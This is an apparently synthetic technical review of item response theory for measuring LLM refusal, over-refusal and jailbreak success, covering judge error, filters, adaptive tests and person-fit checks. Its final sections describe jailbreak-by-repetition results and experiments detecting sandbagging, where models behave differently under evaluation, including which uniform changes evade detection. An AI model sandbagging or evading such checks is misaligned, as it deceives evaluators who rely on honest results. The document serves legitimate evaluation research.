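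A model can also change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one service again after two months, and its scores differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with an expected 2.0%. They concluded that the underlying behaviour had changed. Without the expected figure, the 33.6% would be much weaker evidence of a change, because the typical service they retested was inconsistent on 25% of TruthfulQA items.

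### What a recorded refusal includes

A recorded refusal may come from a separate classifier that some providers run to block requests or replies, rather than from the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged these blocks separately when screening six commercial models for refusals on 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks.

A filter outside the model can account for much of a measured refusal rate. Suppose a model would refuse 5% of a set of equally difficult harmless prompts, and a filter blocks enough of the others to raise the rate to 20%. Three quarters of the measured over-refusal would then come from the filter, and the system's estimated strictness in a Rasch model would rise by about 1.6 logits. That estimate is useful to a company choosing a service, but it is a poor measure of the model's own tendency to refuse. A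 filter that covers only some subjects, such as biology, could also make refusals on those subjects look like a separate trait.

The judge is another source of error. Stewart and colleagues note that a failed item reflects their two judges' decision, which may be wrong. Jordan also used two language-model judges and checked them by labelling 100 replies by hand. When the judges agreed, Jordan's label matched theirs 91% of the time.

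Suppose a judge misread 9% of refusals and 9% of compliant replies. If models truly refused a prompt 99% of the time, the judge would record compliance in 9.8% of cases, and about nine in ten of those would be mistakes. Such random errors flatten a prompt's curve and lower its estimated discrimination. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose applying IRT to the judges themselves, partly to check whether their scoring stays stable when the wording of their instructions changes.

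Scores can also change when researchers repeat a query. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' retests, 25% of scores changed on TruthfulQA and 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. If every score were a coin flip, half would change, so 25% is a lot of noise, unlike 2.8%.

The benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 questions their method ranked most suspect, 95% had a wrong label according to a separate check by language models. They studied multiple-choice and preference benchmarks, and the method may not work on over-refusal benchmarks. If OR-Bench-Hard labels a harmful prompt as harmless, more compliant models will still be more likely to answer it, so the prompt's curve will look normal.

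Finally, these benchmarks usually present each prompt at the start of a new conversation, but the ranking of models can change later in a conversation. Jordan asked models for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. When this was the first request, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 58.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time. When it followed a more extreme version designed to make the model refuse, the order reversed, and GPT-5.6 Sol complied 43.3% of the time and Opus 5 65.8%. The size of the reversal may not generalise, because the 60 requests were all of one type and Jordan had selected ones that Opus 5 sometimes refused.

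### The case for using the estimates anyway

In IRT's favor, trait positions are much easier to estimate than item values. A model's position is estimated from hundreds of replies, so errors in individual prompts partly cancel out. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fitted an IRT model to 17 language models that were marking students' answers. Its estimates of the models' ability were highly stable between two halves of the answers, while its estimates of difficulty were noisier between two halves of the models.

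*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for item values, finding that 12 models chosen to span a wide range of ability were enough for stable difficulty estimates. Its checks included whether the fitting procedure had converged, but convergence doesn't show that 12 different models would give the same difficulties.

Zhang and colleagues' simulation showed that repeated sampling also helps, because it reduces the noise in each cell. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, adding 50 models with precise probability scores to 100 models with right-or-wrong scores reduced errors in the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong scores. But asking one model the same question again does not add an independent model. Buran and Čadek also found, in *Benchmarks as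 Random Variables*, that repeated runs on tests of mathematics and tool use can vary more than independent draws would, so a calculation that assumes independence may overstate how much precision the runs add.

Held-out checks guard against fitting traits to noise, but they are a weak test of item values. Stewart and colleagues' three-trait Rasch model, which gives all the prompts the same discrimination, predicted hidden replies almost as well as their three-trait 2PL, so good predictions don't show that the individual discriminations are right. Reporting uncertainty would help for the least certain items. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates to a neural version of IRT and notes that they matter most for items with few contrasting responses.

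The safest conclusions are about how models rank, especially when the differences between them are large. Even then, Jiang and colleagues' simulations show that some methods can misrank models when the pool is small or unevenly distributed. More prompts would not correct a ranking distorted by a provider's filter or a biased judge, because the same error would affect the new replies.

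## What trait estimates add to raw compliance rates

IRT estimates are most dependable for ranking language models, but raw compliance rates also rank them, without estimating any hidden quantities. When every language model has answered every prompt, the two rankings are usually almost the same, and under the Rasch model they are identical. Trait estimates can add most when language models have answered different prompts. Researchers also claim that these estimates help predict replies, separate the safest models and average benchmarks, but simpler methods could provide much of each benefit.

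### Why the count is enough in the Rasch model

Let xⱼ be 1 if a model refuses prompt j and 0 if it complies. Under the Rasch model, multiplying the probabilities of all its replies and collecting terms gives

P(x₁, …, x_M | θ) = [ e^(rθ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − bⱼ)) ] × e^(−Σ xⱼbⱼ),

where r is the number of refusals. The part in square brackets depends on θ, but the replies enter it only through r. The last part depends on which prompts the model refused, but not on θ. Exchanging one refusal for another therefore multiplies the likelihood by the same factor at every θ, which cannot move its peak. Statisticians call r a sufficient statistic for θ. As the textbook chapter *Sufficiency* explains, the pattern of replies then holds no further information about the trait.

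The likelihood peaks where the expected number of refusals equals the observed number:

r = Σ σ(θ − bⱼ).

The right-hand side rises with θ, so a model with more refusals always gets a higher estimate, but only if the sum runs over the same prompts for every model.

In the invented matrix at the start, models B and C each refused three of the five prompts, so the Rasch model gives them the same θ. They differ only in that B refused P3 and C refused P5. If P5 is two units more difficult than P3, B's row is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as C's at every θ. This difference in likelihood is not evidence about which model is stricter.

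### Weighted scores in the 2PL

Stemler and Naples (2021), in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, ask whether students with the same test score know the same amount. Similarly, two language models that refuse the same number of prompts may have different trait estimates under the 2PL, because the sufficient statistic is a weighted count, Σ aⱼxⱼ, in which each refusal counts in proportion to the prompt's discrimination, aⱼ.

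If four prompts have discriminations of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2, a model that refuses only the first two has a weighted score of 1, and a model that refuses only the last two has a weighted score of 4. Both have a compliance rate of 50%. If all four prompts have a difficulty of 0, the models' trait estimates under the standard normal prior are −0.5 and 0.5.

When all models have been given the same prompts, the 2PL weights each response by how sharply the prompt separates strict models from lax ones. The weights don't depend on difficulty, so a model gets no extra credit for refusing a prompt that most models answer.

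The weights also don't reflect how harmful each request is. A request for a rude limerick may get a larger weight than a request for a nerve agent if refusals of the limerick correlate more strongly with the general trait. A company worried mainly about weapons would do better to choose its own weights and publish them.

It is unclear whether the data require unequal weights. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' comparison, the 2PL had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model had the better BIC on seven. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the 2PL was better on both criteria, with discriminations ranging from 0.27 to 8.11, yet the θ estimates from the 2PL and Rasch models correlated at 0.977. Even a thirtyfold range of weights changes scores little when each score adds up replies to hundreds of prompts that mostly rank the language models the same way.

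### How much the rankings change

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a 2PL model to each of six safety benchmarks and compared the trait estimate θ with the raw safety score. The rank correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00.

They also drew random subsets of prompts, ranked held-out models by raw score and by θ, and checked each ranking against the full benchmark. They report results for two subset sizes per benchmark, twelve comparisons in all. The raw score did better in six and θ in three, with three ties. θ led by at most 0.01, while the raw score's largest lead was 0.06, on a multiple-choice biology test for which they had only 29 models, ten of them held out.

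This comparison favours the raw score because the target was the raw score on the full benchmark. It shows that θ is no better at reproducing that full-benchmark score, but not which of the two better measures a model's tendency to refuse. Testing that would need a separate target, such as replies to new prompts.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference. Across their 61 configurations, θ and the overall jailbreak rate had a rank correlation of 0.811, and 43% of the configurations moved by at least ten places between the two rankings. But θ is a model's trait position in English, while the overall rate averages ten languages. When they compared trait positions with raw rates within each language, a weighted measure of rank agreement was above 0.90 in every language, including English. Much of the difference in ranking therefore comes from comparing an English measure with a multilingual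 one, and a table of raw rates by language would show the same differences.

The same applies to pairs of models with nearly equal overall rates but different θ values. One may be lax in English and strict in Bengali, and the other the reverse. The overall rate hides this because it pools the languages, but separate raw rates for each language would show it.

### Models that faced different prompts

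The case for IRT is strongest when models have answered different prompts. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, compares two systems. One has a trait position of 2.0 and takes only hard items, with an average difficulty of 1.0. The other has a trait position of −0.5 and takes only easy items, with an average difficulty of −1.5. Each system is one unit above the average difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both succeed 73% of the time. If the items were prompts and success meant refusal, both models would have a compliance rate of 27% despite very different levels of strictness.

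Kang then simulated larger comparisons. With no missing results, raw averages and a 2PL both ranked the systems perfectly. In one test of eight security products against six types of attack, a third of the results were missing, and some products had faced mainly easy or mainly hard attacks. The ranking by averages correlated at 0.809 with the true ranking, while the 2PL's ranking was still perfect. In the most extreme of 150 further conditions, with 70% of results missing and a wide range of difficulty, the correlation for averages fell to 0.24. It never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random. The 2PL's correlation stayed above 0.99 throughout.

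These simulations show why averages fail, but they probably exaggerate how well IRT would work on refusal data. Kang generated the results from a 2PL with one trait, so the fitted model had the correct form. Each system also had at least 100 trials on every item it took. Refusal studies often have one reply per prompt and may involve several traits.

IRT also needs some models to have answered prompts from both the easy and the hard set. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell from the replies whether a set is hard or its models are lax. Kang required at least three systems for every item. *Application*, another chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, recommends building a bank of prompts with known item values, so that evaluators can give new models different prompts and still place them on one scale. If two models have many prompts in common, comparing their raw rates on those prompts is simpler.

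Whether IRT can correct for missing replies depends on why they are missing. It can adjust for a model having received fewer hard prompts, but not for a judge that declines to grade harmful answers. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 prompts and the judge leaves half of those 20 replies ungraded. The recorded compliance rate falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), and θ will also make the model look too strict, because half of the compliant replies are missing from the matrix.

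### What IRT cannot make comparable

Zhang and colleagues support their case against raw rates by citing *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), in which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid. Their argument concerns more than the mix of prompts. They say a meaningful comparison needs rates that estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. Trait estimates can fail both conditions for the same reasons as raw rates.

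Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which try to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On Llama 2 13B, one method had a success rate of 0.89 and the other 0.31. But the first method generated 392 replies per prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second generated only one. If a prompt succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies highly random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

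The single-reply success rate does not determine the success rate over repeated attempts. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, 89% of prompts will succeed at least once in ten attempts. If half the prompts succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, the single-reply rate is still 20%, but the ten-attempt rate is only 50%. IRT helps because it estimates a separate probability for each prompt. But the estimates must be accurate even when the probability is very small. Over 392 attempts, a 0.1% chance per reply gives a success rate of 32%, while a 1% chance gives 98%. If a researcher fits an IRT model to a matrix that scores some language models on one reply and others on their worst of many, the θ estimates will include the effect of that scoring difference.

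Judges can create false differences in the same way. If a judge recognises a share t of truly successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of failed ones as successes, the expected success rate is

tα + f(1 − α),

where α is the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures for the first system, against 90% and 30% for the second. In a Rasch model with equally difficult prompts, the two systems would differ by about 0.57 in θ, although they are equally safe.

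The prompts may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from an earlier study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of ten prompts about political activities, might break it for seven and would not for two. An IRT model is fitted without reference to the policy. If strict language models tend to refuse the dating question and lax ones answer it, the prompt will have a normal rising curve and good discrimination, and refusing it will raise a model's "safety" estimate.

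### Predicting individual replies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their IRT model could predict whether hidden replies were safe better than simple rates could. They hid a random 20% of the replies, then all replies in one language, then all replies from one developer's models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply receives a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

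| Basis of the forecast | Random replies hidden | One language hidden | One developer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall rate | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Model's rate in the language | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Prompt's rate in the language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| IRT without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full IRT model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The full model did best on random replies, with an AUC of 0.939 averaged over five splits. But the prompt's refusal rate alone, with no information about which model is answering, scored 0.894. The IRT model did slightly worse than the refusal rate when it left out τ, the term for prompts that are unusually hard in one language.

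None of the simple methods used both the model's rate and the prompt's rate. An obvious baseline would add the two on the log-odds scale, which would be very close to a Rasch model. The table therefore shows that knowing both the model and the prompt is better than knowing only one, but not how much the rest of the IRT model adds. Ai2's comparison of multidimensional IRT with average scores was similarly uneven, since the average score contained no information about individual questions.

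The IRT model's result for a hidden language is less impressive than it looks. Four of the five simple methods the team tested (the table leaves out two of them) score exactly 0.500 there, because they either use one figure for everything or depend on data from the hidden language. The IRT model can still use what it learned about each model and prompt from the other nine languages. A simple method could also use each prompt's average refusal rate in those nine languages, but the team did not test this. The result supports only the conclusion that information about models and prompts carries over between languages, and raw rates might show the same.

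When all of one developer's models were held out, the rate at which other models refused a prompt in the same language predicted the held-out models' responses better than the full IRT model did (0.863 versus 0.834). This is unsurprising, because a model's θ cannot be estimated without any of its replies.

AUC also measures only whether the forecasts are in the right order. Zhang and colleagues compared predicted probabilities of a safe reply with observed frequencies and found a typical error of about 14 percentage points, which is large enough to matter to anyone who needs to know how often a model will comply.

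### Differences at the ceiling

Raw scores are close together when nearly every model refuses nearly every prompt. On Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Those models had θ values from 1.19 to 6.06. They conclude that IRT can separate models with similar raw scores. For example, they say that two models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five standard units.

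The raw counts also show that the two models differ. One gave 43 unsafe replies and the other gave one. Their scores look similar only because both are close to 1. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scores become 3.10 and 6.91, a gap of 3.8 units. Most of the extra separation therefore comes from changing the scale, which doesn't require an IRT model. Listing the number of unsafe replies would be even simpler.

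The term "standard units" is also misleading. About 87% of these models have a θ above 1.19, whereas only about 12% would if θ had a standard normal distribution across them. One unit of θ is therefore not one standard deviation of this pool, and a gap of five units is not as extreme as it would be on an ordinary standardised scale.

Spagliardi and colleagues report no standard errors for these estimates, but they give the formula:

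SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)).

The 1 under the root comes from the prior, so the standard error cannot exceed 1. Even if it were 1 for both models, a gap of 4.87 would be more than three times the standard error of the difference, so the range as a whole is too wide to be noise.

The formula probably understates the error in the highest estimates, though. An estimate settles where the replies pull it away from zero as strongly as the prior pulls it towards zero. If every prompt had a discrimination of 1, the fitted curves would predict about seven unsafe replies for a model estimated at 6.06 that gave only one. Its standard error would be at least 0.35, compared with at least 0.15 for a model at 1.19 with 43 unsafe replies. The prior makes a value as high as 6.06 almost impossible, so it biases that estimate towards zero, and the standard error does not include this bias.

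Small differences near the top mean very little on either scale. A model with three unsafe replies and a model with one differ by 1.1 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 1.2. A judge that wrongly marked two in every thousand safe replies as unsafe would give a perfectly safe model a score of 0.998, below the best model in the table. The 2PL can separate models with the same number of unsafe replies by weighting the prompts they failed, but those weights are among the least stable estimates in the fit for prompts that almost every model refuses.

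A harder test could show whether θ contains extra information at the ceiling. HarmBench covers the same number of models on the same leaderboard, and its prompts separate them better. If θ on Anthropic Red Team predicted the 67 top models' HarmBench results more accurately than the log-odds of their raw scores did, the extra separation would be useful. Spagliardi and colleagues did not try this kind of validation because they consider safety benchmarks too different to have a common target.

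### Averages of opposed benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that an average of benchmark scores can be hard to estimate when the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. They took 25 random prompts from their eight benchmarks and checked how well these reproduced the ranking of models by the average of all eight. The rank correlation was 0.65. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any method of choosing the prompts achieved.

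The effect was similar in an average of fewer benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard). With 25 prompts chosen to suit each model, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.96.

The arithmetic is the same for any two opposed measures. If two standardised scores correlate at r, their average has a variance of (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.72, this is 0.14, because a model's strictness raises one score and lowers the other. Reversing one score changes r to 0.72 and the variance to 0.86. If a short test measures each score with an error variance of 0.2, the average has an error variance of 0.1 in both cases. The short test's average then correlates with the true average at √(0.14/0.24), or 0.76, before the reversal and √(0.86/0.96), or 0.95, after it, because the reversal makes the differences between models larger relative to the error.

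Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the average a measure of strictness, which is appropriate for measuring the compliance trait. The reversed average is the wrong score for choosing a model that distinguishes well between requests, even if it is easier to estimate.

IRT is not needed to find the conflict either, because correlating the two raw rates would show that models which refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Publishing the rates separately avoids the problem and lets readers decide how much unnecessary refusal they will accept. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators report distinct traits separately and justify the weights in any average. They also point out that an unweighted average gives extra influence to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure, which is true of both raw rates and trait estimates.

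### What the raw rate does better

The raw rate is easy to explain. Readers need no statistical background to understand "The model complied with 28 of these 400 requests", and if they doubt it, they can look at the 28 replies. They can't interpret a trait estimate, such as a θ of 1.3, without knowing the pool of models, the priors and the fitted item values.

A developer testing a new system can calculate its compliance rate on the first day without data from other models, while IRT needs replies from many other models or item values from an earlier study. Refitting with a different pool of models can also change a system's trait estimate, θ, even though its replies and compliance rate stay the same.

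Most importantly, the raw compliance rate estimates a frequency that people may care about. Chouldechova and colleagues define the true attack success rate as the probability of success on a harmful request drawn from a specified distribution. If the prompts are a fair sample of the requests a company expects, 28 successes in 400 give an estimate of 7%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. This estimate is valid even if no single trait explains the replies. Few benchmarks are a fair sample of real requests, but the rate still describes exactly how often the model complied on a known list of prompts.

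Once θ and the item values are estimated, averaging the predicted probabilities over any list of prompts from the study converts θ back into an expected compliance rate. Kang's two systems each succeeded 73% of the time on their own items. If they were language models and success meant refusal, this method would predict compliance rates of 12% and 62% on a shared set of prompts with a difficulty of 0.

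## Shorter tests and checks on single models

Evaluators can use the fitted properties of prompts in two ways that a compliance rate does not allow. They can choose the prompts that would reveal most about a new model's strictness, and so test it with far fewer. They can also check whether a model's replies form a pattern that is unlikely given its trait estimate, which may mean that its behaviour has changed. In the studies so far, well-chosen prompts beat random ones mainly in very short tests, and the pattern check detected some changes much better than others.

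### The information in a reply

The information that a prompt provides about a model is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

and the more information the prompts provide in total, the smaller the standard error of θ. A prompt is most informative when its difficulty equals θ, so that P = 0.5. A prompt with a discrimination of 2 then provides 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information, while a prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 provides 0.0625, or one sixteenth as much. Ten of the sharper prompts would reduce the standard error from 1 (with only the standard normal prior) to 0.30. It would take 160 of the others to do the same.

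If a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, the prompt provides only 0.04 units of information, even with a discrimination of 2. An efficient test will therefore rarely include a request that models almost always refuse, such as one for a nerve-gas recipe, although compliance would be very serious. Evaluators who care about such requests have to add them separately.

### An adaptive test, step by step

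An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier replies. Hofmann and colleagues developed the version that Spagliardi and colleagues apply to safety. The test needs a bank of prompts whose a and b values researchers have already estimated from other models. Suppose the bank contains W (a = 2, b = 0), X (a = 2, b = 1), Y (a = 2, b = −1) and Z (a = 0.5, b = 0.5).

1. The test starts at θ = 0, the mean of the prior. W provides 1.00 units of information there, X and Y provide 0.42 each, and Z provides 0.06, so the test uses W.
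2. The model refuses W. Its estimate rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75.
3. At 0.52, X provides 0.80 units, Y provides 0.17 and Z provides 0.06, so the test uses X.
4. The model complies with X. Its estimate falls to 0.31, with a standard error of 0.63. If it had refused, the estimate would have risen to 1.10.
5. The test continues until it has used a set number of prompts or the standard error is small enough.

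Strict models get harder prompts than lax ones, so with a large enough bank every model will refuse roughly half of its prompts. The raw refusal rate then can't be used to compare models, and evaluators have to use θ.

The need for a bank is a serious limitation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks may not have one. A bank also goes out of date. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions no earlier model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so they can't distinguish between stronger new models. Similarly, a test of a model stricter than any in the original pool would soon reach the prompts that no earlier model had refused.

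*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, adds that adaptive tests take longer to run because each prompt depends on the last reply. They also give models different prompts, which makes the results harder to compare and reproduce. A fixed short test avoids these problems by giving every model the same informative prompts, but those prompts will suit some models better than others.

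### How much the choice of prompts helps

Spagliardi and colleagues judged each short test by how closely its ranking of ten held-out models matched the ranking by raw score on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations at the length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 when they stopped.

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive test | Fixed test | Random items |
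|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The adaptive test's result with six of 5,694 prompts is striking, but its advantage over random choice soon almost disappears. With 38 AIR-Bench prompts, the adaptive test scored 0.94 and random choice 0.93. A correlation of 0.90 among ten models would still allow the first and third models to swap places, and the fifth and seventh as well.

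On SafetyBench, random choice reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. Random questions worked equally well whether the team scored them by θ or by raw rate, so the adaptive test's problem was its choice of questions. The item values came from only 19 models, so chance may have inflated many of the high discriminations that guided the selection. The selection may also have been unrepresentative, since a fixed test that drew evenly on four levels of difficulty scored 0.91 instead of 0.82. Choosing by information still helped in very short tests, giving a correlation of about 0.71 with 19 questions, compared with 0.46 for random choice.

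Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured the error in predicting a model's full-benchmark score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive prompts gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 prompts, the advantage fell to 4% to 21%. With 50, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar limit in tests of ability. Simpler selection methods stopped beating random choice at about 64 questions, although the paper's own adaptive method continued to beat it.

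Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that using ten prompts instead of the full benchmarks gives a saving of 97% to 99%. Most of that saving comes from accepting a small sample. The error of a random sample shrinks roughly with the square root of its size, so 15 to 23 random prompts would match the 18% to 34% lower error of ten adaptively chosen ones. Adaptive choice therefore saves about five to 13 prompts per model, and only after researchers have run the full benchmark on many other models.

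Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that most random samples give small errors but a few give much larger ones, because a sample that happens to be too hard or too easy shifts nearly every model's score in the same direction. Their remedy, which doesn't need IRT, is to draw several random samples and keep the one on which a few inexpensive models score closest to their scores on a larger set. On 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the items kept, this reduced the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

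### Different results on HarmBench

Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive choice on HarmBench, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one. One reason may be that they measured different things. Suppose three models have true scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a short test predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The test ranks the models correctly, but two of the predicted scores are wrong by 0.2. Adaptive choice could therefore improve the predicted scores without improving the ranking.

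Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the item values from about twice as many models as Spagliardi and colleagues, which should make their choice of prompts more reliable. Spagliardi and colleagues used all 400 prompts, including the 100 about copyright that are apparently missing from the other study. A random sample will contain about the same share of copyright prompts as the full benchmark, but an adaptive test that assumes a single trait may choose too many or too few.

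The random baselines also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models directly by their raw score or θ on the random prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a regression to predict full scores from both raw score and θ, for random and adaptive tests alike. The regression should have made their random baseline harder to beat, yet the adaptive test still did better.

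HarmBench seems easy to shorten because models differ widely on it. Its scores on the HELM leaderboard are widely spread, and even a crude test can rank models that are far apart. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest the opposite explanation, that models differ little on it. Calculating both measures for both kinds of test on the same replies would show how much each difference matters.

### What a short test inherits

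A short test can't be more meaningful than the benchmark it reproduces. If the full benchmark mixes willingness to help with memory for copyrighted text, an accurate short version will mix them too, and it will also reproduce the judge's mistakes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an average of opposed benchmarks is hard to interpret even when a test estimates it efficiently.

A separate short test for each trait avoids some of the mixing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of their three factors. Using the strictness test instead of random prompts reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.047, but the contextual harm test reduced it only from 0.067 to 0.065. The truthfulness test ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a test that spread the same number of prompts across all eight benchmarks.

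### Replies that do not fit the estimate

A person-fit statistic measures how unusual a pattern of replies is for someone with a given trait estimate. Testing organisations use such statistics to look for cheating, for example when a candidate misses easy questions but answers hard ones. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives the formula for a popular version, l_z:

l_z = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ) / √(Σ wⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)), where wⱼ = ln(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)).

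For refusal, xⱼ is 1 if the model refused prompt j, and Pⱼ is the fitted probability of refusal. The weight wⱼ is positive if refusal was likely and negative if compliance was likely, so an unexpected reply always lowers the total. Suppose models E and F receive five prompts with a discrimination of 1, and each refuses three. With the standard normal prior, both have a θ of 0.27.

| Difficulty | P(refusal) | Weight | E's reply | E's term | F's reply | F's term |
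|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.91 | 2.27 | Refused | 0.21 | Complied | −2.06 |
| −1 | 0.78 | 1.27 | Refused | 0.28 | Refused | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 | Refused | 0.12 | Refused | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.73 | Complied | 0.24 | Complied | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −1.73 | Complied | 0.26 | Refused | −1.47 |

The terms add up to 1.11 for E and −2.89 for F. The denominator is 1.11 for both, so l_z is 1.00 for E and −2.61 for F. The models have the same compliance rate and θ, but F complied with the prompt that was easiest to refuse and refused the one that was hardest to refuse.

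In a long test where θ is known, l_z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so about 10% of ordinary test-takers score below −1.28. In practice, researchers estimate θ from the same replies. Sinharay explains that this makes l_z vary less, so the usual cutoffs flag too few cases. Corrections exist, but they can be inaccurate in short tests. In simulations with 12 questions, one common correction flagged 1.7% of ordinary test-takers when it should have flagged 1%. Five prompts can illustrate how to calculate l_z, but they are too few to judge a model.

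### Detecting changed behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect sandbagging, or behaving differently in an evaluation than in ordinary use. They instructed models to change their behaviour on every prompt or only on some, and gave them 196 direct HarmBench requests. They set the cutoff at −0.87 because 10% of 171 unaltered models scored below it.

When the change affected only some prompts, l_z flagged 90% of runs in one version of the experiment (28 of 31) and 97% in another (29 of 30). When it affected every prompt, l_z flagged only 35% (11 of 31), ranging from 18% to 70% depending on the instructions. A model that becomes stricter on everything can look like an ordinary model with a higher θ. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* explains that l_z is most sensitive to random-looking answers and less sensitive to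 other unusual patterns, such as giving the same answer throughout.

A false alarm rate of 10% is high if few models sandbag. Suppose five of 100 models behave differently on some prompts and l_z detects all five. It will also flag nine or ten of the other 95, so about two thirds of the flagged models will be false alarms.

A person-fit flag marks replies as unusual but doesn't show why. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions among the possible causes in a maths test. With language models, a provider's filter that blocks only one subject or a second trait that the IRT model leaves out could cause misfit. Sinharay recommends combining person-fit statistics with other evidence instead of treating them as proof of fraud.

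Earlier results from the same model can provide such evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated θ with 40 prompts and compared it with the model's previous value, which flagged 84% of the runs in which the change affected every prompt. Using both checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind, but either check can raise a false alarm on an unaltered model. If evaluators can repeat the same prompts, comparing raw compliance rates might reveal a large uniform change just as well.

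Comparing individual replies can also show that a provider has substituted another model of similar strictness. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-prompt test could not separate on any benchmark. The scored responses of the two models in those pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items. This comparison requires saved replies and an estimate of how much an unchanged model's replies vary, but it doesn't require IRT.

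The experiments induced sandbagging only through instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models that developers had trained to behave differently during evaluations, and they warn that such models might be harder to detect. A trained model could vary its replies in subtler ways, and if it had always behaved differently in evaluations, there would be no honest earlier results to compare with.
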